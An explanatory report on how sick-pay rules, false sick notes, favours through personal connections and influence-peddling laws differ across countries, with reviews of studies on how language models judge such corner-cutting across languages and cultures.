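The British figures come from Acas' *Statutory sick pay*, the German one from Arbeitskammer des Saarlandes' *Entgeltfortzahlung* and the Norwegian ones from Nav's *Sykepenger*. In Norway, the employer pays sick pay for the first 16 days and the state pays after that, so the employer bears the full cost of a short absence.

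Until April 2026, British employees received no statutory sick pay for the first three days of an illness, and people who earned very little received none at all. A woman who earns £600 over a five-day week and has no company sick pay used to lose £120 for one sick day. She now gets £24.65, a fifth of the £123.25 weekly rate, so she loses £95.35. Someone who earns £100 a week for two days' work used to lose £50 for a sick day and now loses £10.

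About 25% of British employees get only the statutory amount when they are ill, according to the government's *Statutory Sick Pay factsheet*, which estimates that reforming sick pay will cost businesses an extra £450 million a year. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Upcoming statutory sick pay changes give employers a headache* (2026) points out that employers now have to pay for occasional sick days as well as longer absences. The reform reduces the pay employees lose when they stay at home with a cold, whether the cold is real or invented.

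Germany's governing coalition agreed in early July 2026 to move in the other direction, by requiring a certificate from the first day of absence and no longer letting doctors certify an illness by telephone. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has repeatedly complained that Germans are off sick too much, and partly blames telephone certificates, according to ntv's *Beschäftigte sollen Krankschreibung schon ab erstem Fehltag vorlegen* (2026). The details of the plan were unclear from the start. A government spokesman said it didn't mean that people should go to the doctor on the first day, according to Apotheke Adhoc's *Krankschreibung ab Tag 1*.

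By late August the labour minister, Bärbel Bas, was questioning the plan, according to taz's *Krankschreibung ab dem ersten Tag* (2026). Her successor, Alexander Schweitzer, left the first-day certificate requirement out of a draft law dated 10 November, according to the news aggregator HeadTopics' *Arbeitsminister Schweitzer legt Reformentwurf ohne Attestpflicht vor*. The coalition could still restore it, but for now the three-day rule stands, so an AI agent that relied on the July headlines would give Germans the wrong advice.

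### Do certificates reduce absence?

The best evidence comes from a Swedish experiment, which Patrik Hesselius, Per Johansson and Laura Larsson analysed in *Monitoring Sickness Insurance Claimants* (2005). In the second half of 1988, the authorities in Gothenburg and the northern county of Jämtland let some residents go without a doctor's certificate until the fifteenth day of an illness, while everyone else still needed one on the eighth. Date of birth decided who got the longer period, so the two groups should have been equally healthy.

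People allowed more time off before needing a certificate stayed off work about 6.6% longer on average, but they didn't call in sick more often. The certificate seems to have affected when people went back to work, not whether they stayed home. The experiment can't show whether people were really sick on the extra days, since some may have gone back too early under the stricter rule.

In a later paper on the same experiment, *Sick of Your Colleagues' Absence?* (2009), Hesselius, Johansson and Peter Nilsson found that people who still needed a certificate on the eighth day also took more time off if many of their colleagues could go longer without one. They may have thought it unfair to be held to a stricter rule than their colleagues. If so, how acceptable an absence seems depends partly on the workplace.

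Self-certification periods in the Nordic countries range from 0 to 14 days, and Fleten and colleagues, who study sick leave in Norway, report no apparent link between generous rules and high absence. This comparison between countries is weaker evidence than the Swedish experiment because the countries also differ in sick pay, job security and the age of their workers.

Stricter rules could lengthen absences. *Umfrage* summarises a survey on the first-day certificate commissioned by the VdK, a German welfare association. 60% of respondents said the rule wouldn't change their behaviour, 21% said they would get a certificate for more days as a precaution, and 14% said they would be more likely to go to work ill. People are not very good at predicting their own behaviour, but the 21% have a plausible motive, since a longer certificate could save them a second visit to the doctor.

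### How often people invent an illness

There is far less evidence on invented illnesses than on total absence. In a 2017 online Harris Poll of several thousand full-time workers in the United States, run for the job site CareerBuilder, around 40% said they had called in sick in the past year when they felt well. In a 2019 ComRes poll for the BBC, about two in five adults in Britain said they would fake an illness to get a day off.

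The American question was about common practice, and the British one was about willingness, which is closer to approved practice. Some of the Britons who would fake an illness may never have done so, and some Americans who did may disapprove of it. The polls therefore don't show whether Americans or Britons invent more sick days. The closest question in the World Values Survey is about wrongly claiming government benefits, which concerns the state rather than an employer.

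"Sick when well" is also hard to define. In its training slides for employers, NHO (2024), the main Norwegian employers' federation, describes running into an employee at a shopping centre, loaded with bags, while the employee is on sick leave. NHO recommends first talking to the employee to clarify the facts. That's sensible, because a roofer with a bad shoulder can be unfit for work and still able to carry shopping. An employer who still has doubts can withhold sick pay, and the employee can then turn to Nav.

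### Certificates that no doctor stands behind

A doctor's certificate is much stronger evidence of illness than the employee's word. In an August 2024 ruling reproduced by Omnilex (2024), Germany's Federal Labour Court called it the most important evidence. False certificates are therefore valuable, and websites sell them.

In September 2025, a higher labour court in Hamm, Germany, upheld the dismissal without notice of an IT consultant who had bought a medical certificate online without any contact with a doctor. His employer found out when it tried to retrieve the electronic version and there wasn't one. The court ruled against him because he had pretended that a doctor had assessed him, so the employer didn't need to prove that he was well. The same year, a court in Singapore fined a software developer S$5,000 for forging a medical certificate to get paid leave.

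Cases involving AI are less well documented. In late 2025, Indian newspapers reported that an employee had obtained paid leave with an AI-generated photograph of an injured hand. The reports relied on a single LinkedIn post, and the picture was not a medical certificate, so this is weak evidence of how common such fakes are, but it shows why a manager might stop trusting pictures. Employers who retrieve sick notes electronically from the insurer have some protection, because a convincing forgery doesn't help if the insurer has no record of it. A forged note is probably more likely to work where employers still rely on paper.

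### A real cold, an invented cold and a doctor's certificate

An AI agent may receive three requests that sound alike. One user has a cold and asks the agent to write a message to her manager. Another feels fine and asks for the same message. A third asks the agent to produce a doctor's certificate.

| Request | What is false | Who would be deceived | What changes with the country |
|---|---|---|---|
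| Message about a real cold | Nothing | Nobody | How many days the message covers, and what it should contain |
| Message about an invented cold | That the user is ill | The employer | How much pay the user gets for the lie |
| Doctor's certificate | That a doctor assessed the user | The employer, and sometimes an insurer | Whether anyone needs it, and how easily the employer can check it |

The country matters most when the request is honest. A message to a German employer should include the expected length of the illness. According to the trade union lawyers at DGB Rechtsschutz (2016), the law doesn't prescribe a form, so an email or text message is enough, and either gives the employee better proof than a phone call. An employee who is abroad must also give her address there, according to betanet (2025), a German information service on social law. In the Netherlands, the agent should leave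 the cold out of the message, because the employer isn't entitled to know about it. The agent should check the company's policy before telling an American employee that a message is enough.

The agent also has to work out which country's rules apply. Usually only one country's do, though it may not be the country where the user is. Nav explains that a person who works in several countries can be covered by only one country's sick pay law at the time they fall ill. By contrast, an importer who pays a customs officer can break the laws of two countries at once.

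The agent can't verify an illness and shouldn't try. British and Norwegian employers accept a statement without evidence for the first few days, so an agent that asked for any would be stricter than the employer. The agent will therefore write the message for a user who hides being well but not for one who admits it. That is unfair to the more candid user, but the alternative is to question everyone who really has a cold.

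If the user says the cold is invented, the agent should not write the message in any of the five countries. A British appeal tribunal held in *Metroline West v Ajaj* (2015) that making up an excuse for an absence is dishonest and a fundamental breach of the employment contract. German employers can dismiss someone without notice for faking an illness and reclaim the pay. In an American job without sick pay, the employer doesn't pay for the missed day but still has to find cover at short notice. Under Dutch privacy rules, the user doesn't have to invent symptoms, but "I'm ill" is still untrue. Writing the message would breach a worldwide minimum standard of honesty toward third parties, if agents are held to one.

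The agent should ask why the user wants the day off, because there may be a lawful way to get it. Norwegian parents with a sick child, for example, have care leave on top of their own self-certified days. A user who is simply tired can ask for a day's holiday or swap a shift, and the agent can write that message instead. Someone who says "I'm not ill, I just can't face work" for the third week running may be ill, and the agent should suggest seeing a doctor.

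Faking a doctor's certificate is forgery in all five countries, even if the employee really has a cold. The maximum sentence is five years in Germany, six in the Netherlands and ten in England. The agent can instead book an appointment, by video where local rules allow it, and tell the manager when the certificate will arrive.

An AI agent asked for a "sick note" should first check what the user means, because the term can refer to either a self-certification form or a doctor's fit note. If a British employee has been off for four days and her company wants a form, it is asking for self-certification, which she is supposed to complete herself. The agent can fill in that form for her to check and sign. An agent that refused every request for a "sick note" wouldn't help her, and might send her to a doctor who can charge for a fit note she doesn't need.

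## Favours through personal connections

A German employee who needs a doctor's certificate by Monday may find that the surgery has no free appointments. She may still get one if the receptionist is an old school friend. Nobody pays or lies for this favour, but another patient may have to wait longer and will probably never find out why.

People do such favours everywhere, and several languages have their own word for the practice.

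### Guanxi, wasta, blat, jeitinho and pulling strings

The Chinese word *guanxi* means "relationships", and people use it for ties that carry an expectation of help. These ties often start from something shared, such as a school, a home town or an employer, and they last because each side returns favours. For example, a woman in Chengdu whose father needs a heart specialist phones a former classmate at the hospital, and the classmate finds a gap in the schedule. Two years later the classmate asks whether her firm takes interns, because his son needs a placement. She hasn't promised him anything, but she would find it hard to refuse.

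The Arabic word *wasta* comes from a root meaning "middle" and refers to both the go-between and what the go-between does. According to *Wasta*, a management paper, people use networks of family and kin to bypass formal bureaucratic procedures, and North Africans call similar practices *ma'arifa* or *piston*. For example, a graduate in Amman who has heard nothing about a ministry job might ask his uncle for help, and the uncle might ask a retired official he knows to phone the head of the department.

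People can disapprove of wasta even where it is common and they may need it themselves. Connected in Cairo's *Wasta work and corruption in transnational business* (2014) describes a survey of 421 business students at two Egyptian universities, who thought less of both the competence and the morality of employees who had used wasta to get their jobs. Students will soon compete for jobs with better-connected people, so they have more reason to resent wasta than employees who have already benefited from it.

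*Blat*, the exchange of favours through personal connections, grew out of Soviet shortages, when money alone often couldn't buy decent meat or a good doctor's time. A butcher who put aside a joint of beef for a dentist could expect treatment without the usual wait. Neither owned what they were giving away, because the shop and the clinic belonged to the state. The sociologist Alena Ledeneva, who interviewed Russians for *Russia's Economy of Favours* (1998), found that people recognised blat in others but described their own as helping a friend. A survey asking Russians whether they used blat would therefore have undercounted it. Once the shops filled in the 1990s, money replaced many of these exchanges, though *svyazi*, or "connections", still help people get jobs and permits.

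The Brazilian *jeitinho*, or "little way", often needs no connection. Suppose a woman reaches a government counter five minutes before closing without a required photocopy. She explains that she lost a day's pay and spent two hours on the bus, and the clerk accepts the form and lets her email the copy. He has never met her and expects nothing back. If the photocopy was a formality, nobody else loses, but Brazilians also use the word for less harmless ways around a rule, such as talking one's way to the front of a queue.

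The British call it "pulling strings" when someone uses a personal connection to get a favour. A father might ask a university friend to give his daughter two weeks' work experience at a law firm that receives hundreds of applications. Most research on informal influence concerns countries that psychologists class as collectivist. *Guanxi and Wasta* (Hutchings, 2026) reports that the field has grown considerably in twenty years and now extends to *yongo* in South Korea and *compadrazgo* in Latin America.

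### Do people recognise each other's practices?

Smith, Huang and colleagues (2012) tested whether each practice is peculiar to its own country, in which case outsiders should find it strange, in *How distinctive are indigenous ways of achieving influence*. Students in Brazil, China, Lebanon and the United Kingdom all read three short episodes from each of the four countries. They rated how well each episode represented their own country's practice, how typical such events were there, and how positively they saw them.

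Students found the episodes from their own country typical, but students in other countries also found them somewhat typical. Smith and colleagues conclude that these practices may differ between countries more in how often they occur than in what they are. Students' personal values also predicted how favourably they saw the episodes. *Are indigenous approaches to achieving influence in business organizations distinctive* reports a second study, by Smith, Torres and colleagues, in which managers in five nations rated similar episodes without knowing where they came from. The managers recognised their local practice, but also thought some foreign episodes represented it.

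Most surprisingly, students in all four countries rated pulling strings, the British practice, as typical and viewed it more favourably than guanxi, wasta or jeitinho. This might reflect the particular episodes, since each country was represented by only three and the British ones may have described milder favours. Even so, an AI agent would have little reason to be more suspicious of "ask my cousin" from a user in Beirut than from one in Bristol, since people in both places know the practice.

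### The passenger who saw the accident

Critics of such favours often say that everyone should be treated alike, while defenders say that a decent person stands by friends and family. In 1950 the American sociologists Samuel Stouffer and Jackson Toby wrote a question that forces a choice between the two. You are a passenger in a close friend's car when he hits a pedestrian while driving at least 35 miles an hour where the limit is 20. There are no other witnesses. His lawyer says that if you testify under oath that he was doing 20, it may save him from serious consequences. Does your friend have a definite right, some right or no right to expect this of you, and what would you do?

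Stouffer and Toby gave 648 students at Harvard and Radcliffe versions of the question and three other dilemmas about friends. About a quarter took the friend's side over the accident, but about 70% did so when a company director had to decide whether to warn a friend about a secret board decision that would otherwise ruin him. The same Americans could therefore look strict or loyal depending on the example.

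*Riding the Waves of Culture* (Trompenaars, 1997) reports answers from 31 countries. Fons Trompenaars, a Dutch management consultant, used the passenger question in his workshops, along with two others based on Stouffer and Toby's. In one, a restaurant critic has to review a friend's bad restaurant. In the other, an insurance company's doctor has doubts about a friend's health. Trompenaars calls people "universalist" if they put the general rule first and "particularist" if they put the relationship first.

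| Country | Speeding driver | Bad restaurant | Insurance doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 97% | 71% | 68% |
| United States | 93% | 66% | 57% |
| United Kingdom | 91% | 58% | 60% |
| Czech Republic | 83% | 49% | 24% |
| Japan | 68% | 55% | 64% |
| China | 47% | 50% | 57% |
| Russia | 44% | 47% | 29% |
| South Korea | 37% | 45% | 44% |

*Share of respondents who put the rule before the friend, in Trompenaars' figures.*

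In the case of the speeding driver, Venezuela had the lowest share of people who put the rule first, at 32%, and Brazil's share was fairly high at 79%. Trompenaars writes that two-thirds of Venezuelans would lie for the friend, which goes slightly beyond his data. He counted people as putting the rule first if they said the friend had no right to the lie, or had some right but they wouldn't tell it. He put everyone who said the friend had a "definite right" in the other group, even if they would have refused to lie.

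The gap between countries depends heavily on the case. Americans were stricter than the Chinese by 46 points on the speeding driver and 16 points on the restaurant, but level with them on the insurance doctor. The Czech figure fell from 83% to 24% from one case to another. The Japanese and Indonesians were stricter on the insurance doctor than on the restaurant, by 9 and 11 points respectively. Trompenaars suggests that they may have seen the doctor as owing loyalty to a company, which is itself a relationship. A country where people protect friends in court won't necessarily be one where they do so at work, let alone in a housing office.

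The two sides also react in opposite ways to the same facts. In one workshop, a British woman said she couldn't answer without knowing how badly the pedestrian was hurt. A French participant agreed, because a serious injury would give the friend an absolute right to support. But the British woman had meant that a serious injury would make it more important to tell the truth. Trompenaars adds that each side tends to think the other corrupt. One distrusts people who will always help their friends, and the other distrusts people who "would not even help a friend".

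Both positions have merit. If witnesses lied whenever they liked the driver, courts couldn't protect pedestrians, who are usually strangers to the people in the car. But loyalty is also useful to the public, particularly where the law is, in Trompenaars' words, "a weapon in the hands of a corrupt elite". A witness who expects the police to frame the driver has a better reason to protect him than one who merely likes him.

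The samples are the weakest part of this evidence. Trompenaars surveyed people at companies and people who attended his courses, and about three-quarters of them were managers. Managers in international firms probably differ less between countries than their compatriots do. He says he had at least 100 people per country, but with only 100, chance alone could move a figure by up to 10 points either way. Chance could easily explain the difference between Japan's 68% and France's 73%, but the gap between the United States and China on the driver question is too large for that.

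Geert Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist with a competing model of culture, reanalysed the data in 1996 and found support for only two of Trompenaars' seven dimensions. Hofstede was a rival, but Trompenaars also had a commercial interest, since he sold training based on his model. The figures are now about thirty years old. *7 Dimensions of Culture*, the website of Trompenaars' firm THT Consulting, still has a version of the passenger question and compares visitors' answers with those of whole countries.

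An AI agent probably won't reproduce these differences by itself, because language models give nearly the same answers to questions that weigh kinship against merit, whatever language the questions are in.

### When the law punishes a favour

Trading in influence means giving or taking an advantage in return for someone's real or supposed influence over an official. For example, a businessman might pay a minister's brother €5,000 to speak to the minister about a permit. An ordinary bribery law may not cover this, because the brother doesn't make the decision and the minister may never see the money.

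Countries disagree about whether trading in influence should be a separate crime. The United Nations Convention against Corruption requires its members to criminalise the bribery of their own officials, but only to "consider" criminalising trading in influence. France, Spain and Brazil have such an offence. The United Kingdom and Germany have no general one, though in the United Kingdom a payment meant to make an official act improperly can still be bribery. In China, officials' relatives and close associates commit a crime if they take valuables in return for using the official's position to obtain improper benefits.

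These offences all require some kind of advantage, so they don't cover most of the favours described above. The receptionist who finds an appointment for a school friend gets nothing for it. A promise to return the favour is harder to classify. French law covers "any advantage whatsoever", which could include a promised internship, but a vague sense of owing someone would be very hard to prove.

Some laws also cover unpaid favours. Jordan's anti-corruption law counts accepting wasta as corruption when it cancels someone's right or validates something invalid. So a phone call to find out what happened to a job application is legal there, but a call that takes the job from the best candidate isn't. In Brazil, officials commit a minor offence if they use their position to promote a private interest within the public administration, even if the interest is legitimate and nobody pays them.

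Rules on hiring relatives differ mainly in who counts as a relative. US federal officials may not appoint or promote a relative in their own agency, or recommend one for a job there, and the statute counts first cousins as relatives. In 2008, Brazil's Supreme Court barred public bodies from appointing officials' relatives up to the third degree to positions of trust. That ban doesn't cover first cousins, who are fourth-degree relatives under Brazilian law. Private companies can generally hire whom they like, subject to discrimination law and their own policies, so a father who arranges work experience for his daughter breaks no law in most countries.

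An agent that checked only for payments would therefore miss some violations of the law in Jordan and Brazil. But if it refused to help with any request to a relative, it would block many messages that are legal in every country mentioned here.

### A cousin in the housing office

Suppose a woman in England writes to her agent, "My cousin Samir works in the council's housing office. I applied for a flat five months ago and I've heard nothing. Write to him and get it sorted." She may want to find out what has happened, have her application processed faster, or get a flat ahead of other people. The agent should ask which she wants, and whether the council has asked her for more documents.

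If she wants information, the agent can help. English law entitles applicants to ask how the council is likely to treat their application and roughly how long they may have to wait. The best place to ask is the council's enquiry address, because a reply from there is on record and doesn't depend on Samir. The agent can also write to Samir to ask which team handles new applications and which documents people tend to forget. It shouldn't ask him to open her file, because staff who look up a relative's records without a work reason can lose their jobs, and Samir didn't ask to take that risk.

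A request for speed needs more care. If the council says it deals with new applications within eight weeks, hers is about three months late, and a form may have gone missing. Asking the council to find the form and process her application would put her back where she should have been, but asking Samir to put it on top of the pile would move her ahead of people who applied earlier and have no cousin there. One test is whether any applicant could make the same request through the enquiry address and get the same result. The agent can therefore write a letter reporting a missing form or an eviction date, but not one asking Samir to deal with hers first, since only a relative could ask him that.

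If the council still doesn't answer, she can complain formally or ask her member of parliament to write on her behalf. Asking the MP also uses an influential person to get an official's attention, but every constituent can do it, and the letter goes on record.

If the woman gets a flat ahead of her turn, other people wait longer. Suppose the council lets 30 flats of the right size a year, or about one every 12 days, and she is 90th on the list, so she can expect to wait about three years. If Samir moves her to the top, each of the 89 households ahead of her waits another 12 days, which adds up to 1,068 days, or nearly three years. All the time she gains comes from them, and one of them may be a family in a hostel. English councils must follow their published schemes when they allocate housing, so Samir couldn't lawfully do it anyway. The agent should decline to write the message asking him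 to, even if nobody is paying Samir. If she also planned to send him something in return, the rules on gifts and bribes would apply.

In a city where offices ignore people without connections, the agent has a good reason to contact the cousin, since he may be the only person who will tell the woman whether her form has arrived. That doesn't extend to asking him for someone else's flat, even if she objects that the 89 households probably used cousins too, so their places aren't really theirs. She may be right about some of them, but the agent can't tell which, and the households most likely to lose are those that know nobody in the office.

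The cousin's obligations also vary by country. German law bars officials from handling the cases of close relatives. It doesn't count cousins as close relatives, but officials must tell a superior about anything that could cast doubt on their impartiality. A message to a cousin who is a German official should therefore ask only for general information or for the name of a colleague who can handle the case.

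The agent may still be able to move the woman up the list lawfully. English councils must give reasonable preference to people in overcrowded homes and to those who need to move on medical grounds. If she has had a baby since she applied, or if a doctor has told her the damp in her flat is making her asthma worse, the agent can collect the evidence and send it to the council, which can reassess her priority.

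## How language models answer when the country or language changes

The woman who hoped her cousin would speed up her housing application wrote to her agent in English about an English council. If she had written in Hindi about a housing office in Delhi, the agent might have judged the favour differently, or given the same answer in Hindi. Researchers have partly tested whether a change of country or language changes a model's answers, but mostly with everyday manners rather than bribes, tax returns or sick notes.

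### One story in nine languages

Language models learn from what people write, and people who deal with corrupt officials every week may write about bribes differently from people who never meet one. A model might therefore excuse a bribe more readily in Bengali than in Danish. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, tested this idea by giving six models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3, the same short stories in nine languages. The models rated how acceptable the main character's decision was in each story, from 1 to 5. The languages ranged from Danish to Bengali. Denmark scored 90 out of 100 on Transparency International's 2024 index, where a high score means little perceived corruption, and Bangladesh scored 23.

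Three of the stories are about paying an official. In one, a police officer stops a driver who has done nothing wrong and offers to settle the matter for a small payment. Three more are about undeclared income or goods, and three about favours to relatives or friends. The other six are about protesting and reporting wrongdoing at work, which aren't corner-cutting. As controls, Powdthavee added nine private dilemmas, such as pretending to be ill to get out of a friend's party.

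In his first study, the stories about institutions named the institutional problem openly, and language made almost no difference to the ratings. The nine average ratings of a story had a standard deviation (roughly, their typical distance from the mean) of 0.19 points, compared with 0.20 for the private dilemmas. Language accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation in ratings.

The second study compared explicit and ambiguous versions of each story. In one explicit version, a tradesperson hides some income, knowing that officials in the country routinely misappropriate tax revenue. In its ambiguous version, some public services work, others don't, and it is unclear how the money is used. Before collecting data, Powdthavee registered a prediction that languages would differ more on the ambiguous stories than on the explicit ones. They did, but only slightly, and the main test missed the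 usual .05 threshold for statistical significance (p = .086). As he expected, a secondary comparison found that ratings differed more between languages for the ambiguous stories than for the private dilemmas (p = .007). Ratings of the explicit stories did not differ significantly more than those of the private dilemmas (p = .142).

| Subject of the stories | Explicit wording | Ambiguous wording |
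|---|---|---|
| Paying an official | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Protesting | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Reporting wrongdoing at work | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Undeclared income or goods | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Favours to relatives or friends | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| All 15 stories | 0.15 | 0.18 |

*How far ratings differed between nine languages, as a standard deviation in points on a five-point scale. Averages calculated from Powdthavee's figures for each story.*

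The ambiguous wording did not increase the differences between languages on tax and favours. The smallest difference in either version, 0.04 points, was for the ambiguous story about a manager who hires a relative over a better candidate. The woman writing in Hindi about her cousin would therefore probably get much the same moral judgement as the one writing in English. Even the largest difference on an ambiguous story, 0.34 points for the driver who pays the police officer, is small on a five-point scale.

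The comparison with the private dilemmas is also less reliable than its p-value of .007 makes it look. In the first study, ratings of those dilemmas varied by 0.20 points between languages, more than ratings of the ambiguous stories varied in the second. The stories changed between the two studies, so the significant result may depend on which private dilemmas were used in the second.

Powdthavee also tested whether ratings differed more between languages whose countries have more different institutions, judged by corruption, the rule of law and press freedom. With all nine languages, the correlation on the ambiguous stories was weak and could easily be chance (.158, p = .206). It rose to .517 (p = .033) when he left out Chinese, which he decided to do after seeing the data. He left it out because ratings in Chinese were almost the same as in Danish, and other researchers have found that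 models express Western values even in Chinese. But dropping a language after seeing the data can produce a spurious correlation, and he says the result needs replication. The most permissive ratings were in Hindi, not Bengali, which also doesn't fit a simple link with institutions.

He thinks language has little effect when the wording is explicit because developers train models to respond to signs of corruption the same way in every language. A simpler explanation fits the results about as well. The explicit story describes how the institution works, whereas the ambiguous one leaves a gap that the model may fill with whatever its training text in that language suggests. Both versions of the traffic story describe the officer's offer without using the word "bribe". If the simpler explanation is right, an agent that first finds out how the customs office works should answer more consistently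 across languages than one that guesses.

The choice of model can matter as much as the language. In the first study, DeepSeek V3, the only Chinese-made model tested, gave the stories about institutions an average of 2.36 in Chinese, compared with 2.84 for four Western models Powdthavee selected. The gap was about half as large in English. Powdthavee attributes the difference to political content moderation in Chinese.

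### How well models estimate local norms

In these stories, the model gave its own judgement. An agent meant to follow local norms also has to know what people in a country accept, and four recent models did poorly on a direct test of that. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies had rated how appropriate 150 everyday scenarios were. The scenarios combine 15 behaviours, such as flirting, talking and reading a newspaper, with 10 situations, and concern manners rather than dishonesty. The researchers asked each model to estimate the average rating in each society, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, and repeated every question five times.

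| Model | Size of differences between societies, compared with the survey | Correlation with the survey's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | .27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | .24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | .23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | .33 |

*How four models estimated differences in everyday norms. Perfect estimates would score 100% and 1.*

When two societies differ by a full point on some behaviour in the survey, a model's estimates for them typically differ by about half a point, and may rank them in the wrong order. A correlation of .33 means the estimates account for only about 11% of the variation between societies, and one of .23 for about 5%. Correcting for random noise in the survey and in the models' answers raised the correlations only to between .26 and .40.

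The models did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour, which gives models more to learn from. People also write a lot about bribery and tax evasion, so models may do better on those than on reading a newspaper. But what people write about a country can be wrong, as many guesses in the 18-nation bribery game were.

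About 70% of the survey's respondents were students and the samples weren't nationally representative, but this probably doesn't explain the poor results. The averages for students alone were almost identical to those for all respondents, and asking GPT-5 specifically about university students only raised its correlation from .28 to .30. Models also aren't bad at norms in general, since in an earlier study they estimated everyday norms in the United States more accurately than most human participants did.

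Prompting the models in the language of each society's questionnaire helped a little. Across 16 societies and 30 scenarios, it raised the correlations by .04 to .12 and removed 22% to 69% of the shortfall in the size of the differences. But people in several countries often share a language. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the four models reproduced the differences between their answers, whether the researchers asked in English or Arabic. An agent that infers a user's norms from her language would have the same problem with English, which people speak in Britain, Nigeria and the Philippines.

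### The country a model assumes

When Eriksson and colleagues asked the four models for ratings without naming a society, three gave answers closest to those they had given for the United States. For the fourth, the United States was the second closest. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also among the closest.

The default ratings were less close to Americans' own survey answers. When the researchers ranked the 90 societies by how well their answers matched a model's default ratings, the United States came between 4th and 24th, depending on the model. When no country is specified, a model therefore seems to answer according to its own picture of the United States, which differs somewhat from what Americans said.

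Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, found a similar default in three smaller, downloadable models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B). They turned written profiles of 75 countries into 9,261 scenarios, each with a documented custom. In Indonesia, for example, a host who receives a wrapped birthday present should set it aside to open later. When the prompt didn't mention a country, the models' advice matched the custom 22 to 26 percentage points more often for five English-speaking countries than for the rest. Naming the country cut the gap to between 7 and 9 points.

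The researchers also measured how much naming a country changed a model's internal state just before it started to answer. In all three models, naming the United States changed it least. The further a country was from this default, the more naming it in the prompt improved the advice.

A user who writes "send the inspector a present for the holidays" without saying where she lives may therefore get advice that suits Americans. Both studies are about manners, so extending their findings to gifts and taxes is a guess. The company that runs the agent can often find out the user's country and add it to the prompt with almost no effort. In the tests by Arif and colleagues, adding one sentence that gave the country raised the share of matching advice by 15 to 23 percentage points.

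### Choosing the right answer and writing it

A model may have information about a custom and still not use it. To check this, Arif and colleagues tested each scenario in two ways. In the first test, the model chose between two courses of action, only one of which matched the custom. In the second, it wrote its own advice, and two other models judged whether the advice matched the custom. Human reviewers agreed with these judges about 86% of the time.

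| Model | Chose the matching option | Wrote matching advice | Wrote matching advice after a false claim about the custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.6% | 58.2% | 17.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.7% | 63.2% | 16.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 87.3% | 74.5% | 42.9% |

*Results of Arif and colleagues when the prompt named the country.*

They conclude that multiple-choice tests overstate how well models behave in open conversation. The raw scores support this, but luck could explain much of the gap, because a model that guesses between two options is right half the time. If Llama recognised the custom in 51% of scenarios and guessed in the others, it would score about 75.6%. It wrote matching advice in slightly more than 51% of scenarios. The same correction for guessing gives 67% for Gemma and 75% for Qwen, close to how often they wrote matching advice.

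When the prompt gave a general value such as "Avoiding harm or offense to others is important" instead of a country, Gemma chose the matching option in 94.1% of scenarios but wrote matching advice in only 60.8%. When the prompt stated both the country and the specific custom, Gemma's share of matching advice rose to 93.1%. An agent may therefore follow local norms much less reliably when told to "respect local rules" than when told that "officials in this country may not accept gifts". Similarly, in cheating experiments by Köbis and colleagues, a ban on misreporting worked better than a general appeal to fairness.

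A false claim about the custom hurt the models' advice far more. When the prompt included, for example, the false claim that Indonesians open presents immediately, the advice matched the real custom 32 to 47 points less often than when the prompt gave only the country's name. All three models did worse than when the prompt gave no information about the country.

The models still had the correct information. When the researchers stopped Llama from drawing on the false sentence while it wrote its answer, the share of matching advice rose from 18.0% to 58.0%, nearly the 58.8% it reached without the false sentence. In Gemma, the share rose from 14.2% to 66.5%. Arif and colleagues also found that the models process true and false claims in the same way and do little to check them against other information about the country.

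This matters for corner-cutting because users often justify a request by describing local custom. If a manager tells her agent that "everyone here gives the inspector a bottle at New Year", the claim may change the agent's answer whether or not it is true. The user might be mistaken or lying to get the agent to help.

Two findings make this less alarming. Qwen, the largest of the three models, resisted false claims best, so the even larger models behind many commercial agents may do better. The researchers also trained the models further on examples with false claims. Afterwards, 85% to 93% of the models' answers matched the real custom when the prompt misstated it, even for countries that weren't in the training examples. The training made the models only slightly worse at following true claims.

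### When someone would rather ignore the custom

Even a model with accurate information about a country needs a way to decide when a person may depart from its customs. *SafeWorld* (2024), a benchmark that predates today's agents, treated respect for both local custom and local law as part of safety, on the grounds that breaking either can disturb a community. An agent can respect both only when they agree, and they don't for the parent whose country bans gifts to teachers although most families give them.

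*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tested a different conflict, between a custom and what a person would rather do. In one scenario, a visitor from Niger has finished a meal in an American restaurant, where the custom is to tip 15–20%, but would rather round the bill to the nearest dollar. The model has to choose between the two. The researchers generated 318,720 items like this from material on up to 149 countries. They varied the ages, genders and home countries of the two people in each item, and which of them wanted to depart from the custom.

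The main test covered six mostly small models, which behaved very differently from one another. Mistral nearly always chose the custom, even when both people preferred to ignore it. Llama and GPT-5.4-mini most often let people follow their preference. Changing the country changed the models' choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender.

The models gave people more freedom in Western and Latin American settings and held them to the custom more often in most of Asia, the Middle East and North Africa. Llama allowed personal preferences most in Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and least in Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia. Borah and colleagues warn against reading this pattern as a fact about those countries, because it may come from stereotypes or thin training data. It is still a problem for any agent with users in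 many places. If it carried over to requests for help, a Bangladeshi user could get a stricter answer than an Australian who asked for the same thing.

The models also gave more freedom to visitors than to locals, presumably because people expect locals to know the custom. The models most readily allowed preferences based on taste, identity, health or communication style, and least readily those based on habit or convenience.

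These models may not be strict about corner-cutting, even though it is usually a matter of convenience or small gain, because in many of the cases in this report the custom itself is lax. Where every supplier sends an official a hamper, a supplier who would rather not is departing from custom. A model like Mistral, which follows custom almost regardless, might then send the hamper.

The researchers asked 200 participants in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do in a situation and what people would consider appropriate, much like the distinction between common and approved practice. Brazilians and Indians gave themselves more freedom than they thought was appropriate, while Americans and South Africans gave themselves less, though the differences were modest.

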